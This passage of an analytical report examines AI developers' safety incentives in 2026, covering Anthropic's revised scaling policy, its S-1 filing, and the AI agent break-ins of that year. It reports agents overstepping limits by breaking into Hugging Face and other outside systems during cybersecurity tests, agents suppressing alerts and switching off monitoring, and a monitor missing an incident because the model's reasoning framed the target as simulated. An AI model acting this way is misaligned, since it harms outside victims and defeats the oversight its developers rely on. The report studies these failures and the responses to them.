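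The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation, and the third was that one company might be unable to meet the policy's higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible", but it said it had introduced its own Level 3 safeguards at reasonable cost. It kept the precautions it could afford and dropped its unconditional promise before reaching the much more expensive levels.

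Its account supports both the measurement view and the incentive view. An unclear test result makes it hard to justify a costly pause to colleagues or investors, and gives rivals no reason to pause too. But better tests would not have removed the commercial cost of pausing while rivals continued.

A conditional version of the pledge remains in an appendix. It applies to "highly capable" models, which the February version defined as those that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads everyone else, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic promises to delay as needed to match their safety. If only one competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could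 copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to adopt it, but not necessarily a delay.

The second of these promises could help if developers are willing to be careful as long as everyone else is, because each could then adopt the same rule and lose nothing to the others. But a single careless rival releases Anthropic from the promise. If four competitors each have an independent 80% chance of proving that their precautions are strong, the probability that all four do so is 41%.

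Critics mostly object to the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old policy when making important decisions. He calls the new one a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and decides for itself whether an argument for safety is strong enough. He also cites another commentator, Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic, even while leading, does not meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed.

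*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by an Anthropic insider, replies that the company was always free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the pledge was binding. One critic, commenting on it, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If so, the pledge may have earned Anthropic more trust, and perhaps more recruits, than a weaker promise would have.

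Anthropic has kept some of its newer, weaker promises. It published a long *Risk Report* (2026) in August, as the revised policy requires. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a goal almost three months early by building an automated system meant to find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and the goal did not require it to delay a product.

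Dario Amodei now wants the law to do what the pledge could not. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation and lists Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them. But such a law might not apply to developers in other countries.

### What investors hear and what they reward

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the registration statement (S-1) for its planned public share sale, which shows what a frontier developer tells investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic's filing warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

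The statement is unusual because companies have rarely warned investors about harms that nobody could make them pay for. But it describes the danger mainly as a threat to the business. Anthropic warns, for instance, that if its models develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, it could face safety incidents, new regulation and damage to its reputation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. The focus on risks to the business fits US securities law, which requires companies to disclose only the risks that matter to investors.

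Anthropic also warns that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. That shared risk gives Anthropic a reason to support safety rules for its rivals. It also weakens the reward for Anthropic's own care, because a company that spends heavily on precautions could still lose customers after someone else's accident.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz says he thinks the filing understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He writes that the company does not intend to slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. By his count, it holds $131 billion and has committed to about $800 billion of computing. Anthropic can therefore easily afford more safety research, though not necessarily a long pause.

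A board with the legal power to overrule investors might not be able to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a duty to the organisation's charitable mission, dismissed Sam Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors pushed for his return, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute was not simply about safety, but it showed how much pressure investors can apply.

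Some shareholders ask for precautions, mostly against present-day harms. In 2024 a group of American trade unions asked Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines for the technology. Apple opposed the proposal, which failed with 37.5% of the vote.

Anthropic's new shareholders would have less influence through votes. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of share will leave the founders largely in charge, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust meant to protect the company's mission. Investors who dislike a safety decision could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its next model.

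## What the AI agent break-ins of 2026 changed

Until 2026, loss of control over an AI system was mostly a future risk, with no victims to sue or complain. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The following months show how companies behave when a future risk becomes a present-day harm, although several pressures acted on them at once.

### The break-ins

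OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and searched other companies' systems for answers. They obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and got into parts of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. California's attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, but no court has tested that claim.

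The damage was far short of a catastrophe, but one victim was a company that could investigate, publish its findings and sue. If outside pressure can ever make developers guard against loss of control, it should have done so in this case.

### Disclosure and outside review

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. OpenAI did so on July 20 and told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). By July 29, OpenAI was working with the security company CrowdStrike and had asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, to assess the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face had also published its own technical account by then (Fortune, 2026).

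OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the company began reviewing its test records on July 23, and the earliest incident it reported had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while gathering records for METR, its staff found records that the first search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January.

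Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It also revised its July explanation that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

Anthropic's models had a victim as early as January, but the company didn't know, so it did nothing for months. It started looking only after a competitor's disclosure.

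On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only events from July 7 to July 13. An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The outside analysis therefore left out most of the period in which OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

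The outside researchers also had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says they spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they considered the agents' judgement much worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

### Pauses, staff and a shelved model

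According to Axios, OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and said this work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

Some of OpenAI's changes are meant to last. The company now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the training or testing unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

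Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By August 31 it had resumed the tests and most of the training, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside testers now have to commit to rules on isolating tests, telling the model which targets it may attack, and monitoring in real time.

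Anthropic's largest transfer of staff began in early April, months before these disclosures, when a security effort temporarily took about 150 product engineers off their usual work. The company had concluded that its models were becoming attractive to well-resourced attackers and that its use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. Also in April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing flawed ones faster than it could catch them. Anthropic started both efforts on its own judgement, but it admits overlooking tests run by third parties, where all four of its incidents happened.

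OpenAI paused work again in September. By September 25 it had said it would stop all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

On September 28 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. This was probably one of the more expensive responses, because OpenAI gave up or delayed income from a new product. A failed test led a developer to hold back a model, as the measurement view predicts. But OpenAI was also under investigation and facing heavy criticism, so it is unclear whether the test results alone would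 have stopped the release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12 Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access close to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Outside evaluators had usually tested a model and reported how it performed. With this access, they can also study how staff trained the model and whether staff followed the company's safety policy.

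Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

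Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more independent. In October the company gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block METR's publications and can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms largely fulfil Amodei's promise on access.

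OpenAI has fulfilled less of Altman's. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
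| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader second assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four assessors is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They also can't read the company's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the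 assessors. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to start it.

An earlier trial suggests that even limited access is useful. Between July 21 and August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary. The trial began on the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so the company had probably arranged it before then.

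Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators.

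### Government demands

Axios reported that by August 13 more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in. Such a request protects evidence but doesn't require a company to make anything safer. California opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

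On September 30 a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure did not cause the inquiry, and the FTC may have questioned some companies earlier than the public record shows.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed with President Trump on September 29. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the executives promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. A company that breaks the promise faces no legal penalty. Trump has praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

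California sued OpenAI on November 16, a month after eight other states had sued over ChatGPT. It did so even though, according to the Los Angeles Times, the AI industry had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state wants $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. A court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

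Investigations can also make a company less open. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state has also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The Associated Press reports that the state's complaint cites the company's October admission that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

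### Which pressures produced the responses

The table lists the main responses and whether each came after a publicly known legal demand on that company over the break-ins. The drivers are inferences from the timing and the companies' statements.

| Response | Date in 2026 | After a known legal demand? | Likely drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves engineers to security | From April | No | Own concern; protecting its models from theft |
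| OpenAI discloses the break-in and hires outside reviewers | July 21–29 | No | Reputation; expected lawsuits; own concern |
| Anthropic searches its records and discloses three incidents | July 23–30 | No | OpenAI's disclosure; reputation |
| OpenAI pauses training | Announced August 18 | Unclear | Own concern; reputation; a more capable model on the way |
| Anthropic pauses tests and training | By August 31 | No | Own concern; reputation |
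| Both companies promise embedded evaluators | September 12 | Yes for OpenAI | Reputation; competition; hopes of influencing regulation |
| OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Yes | New incidents and test results; legal risk |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | September 29 | Yes for OpenAI | Political pressure; avoiding binding rules |
| OpenAI names four assessors | November 16 | Yes | The accord; Altman's promise; legal scrutiny |

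Lawsuits did not cause the first disclosures, and no court ordered any of these responses. But a company whose agents have broken into another company's systems can expect a lawsuit long before it receives a letter. OpenAI's decision to hire outside reviewers in July is equally consistent with wanting to understand the failure, calm the public or prepare a legal defence.

OpenAI cites the break-in and the capabilities of its Astra model as separate reasons for its stronger safeguards, so it might have adopted some of them without the break-in.

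The November announcement has even more possible causes. OpenAI named its assessors on the day California sued, but it had said in October that it was finalising the contracts, so it was not simply reacting to the suit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which is some evidence that political pressure mattered. But Altman had promised embedded evaluators, on stronger terms, more than two weeks before the accord.

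Anthropic's April effort is the best evidence that a company will act out of its own concern, although the company also had a commercial interest in protecting its models from theft.

### Why the break-ins may have made safety pay

Before July, OpenAI had stronger safeguards on the models its customers used than on some of the models it was testing. It had not given the agents in the Hugging Face test the instructions and filters that come with its products, or monitored their reasoning. When it later ran a similar test with ChatGPT's usual setup, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

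The economic account predicts this, because customers pay for a product that behaves well but not for monitoring during tests. Part of the reason was also technical, since testers have to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do. But that doesn't explain why monitors were missing, because they can be used without restricting the model.

The break-ins made that neglect look expensive. Suppose an incident costs a developer $2 billion in delays, legal fees and lost contracts, and monitoring that costs $200 million a year would halve the chance of one. If managers put that chance at 5% a year, monitoring saves an expected $50 million a year and looks like a waste. If a break-in convinces them that the chance is 40%, the expected saving rises to $400 million and monitoring is worth buying, even though the law and the technology haven't changed.

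Companies that sell agents have the strongest incentive to prevent break-ins, because their customers want agents that stay within their permissions. Preventing break-ins also protects people who aren't their customers, so the interests of developers and the public have moved closer together on this future risk.

### Reasons for doubt

Companies may have fixed mainly the failure they saw. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents "may not resemble this one". Before the break-ins, Anthropic's tests had never included a task that both had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the target was real or simulated. Anthropic has now added such a test but thinks other gaps probably remain.

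The known failure isn't fully fixed either. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world. Its new live monitors catch the behaviour reliably, but a second new type of monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

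The effort may also fade. In the example above, a few quiet years could bring the managers' estimate back to 5%, and the monitoring would look like a waste again, even if it had prevented break-ins. Many of the 2026 responses were temporary from the start. The August pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's assessments are short pilots. In addition, no law obliges the signatories of the White House accord to keep their promises. But the agents' behaviour may sustain the pressure for safety measures, as it did in September.

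A break-in also leaves evidence and a victim who may notice it, while some future risks would produce neither until it was too late. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a less visible failure. Anthropic introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not cover these contractors' chats for the next 11 months. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous users, and no attack is known to have resulted. Anthropic closed the gap in April 2026, four months before disclosing it in a risk report, so it did not need a public scandal to act. But most press coverage of the report led with other findings. The gap lasted almost a year with no victim to report it, whereas OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents within about ten days.
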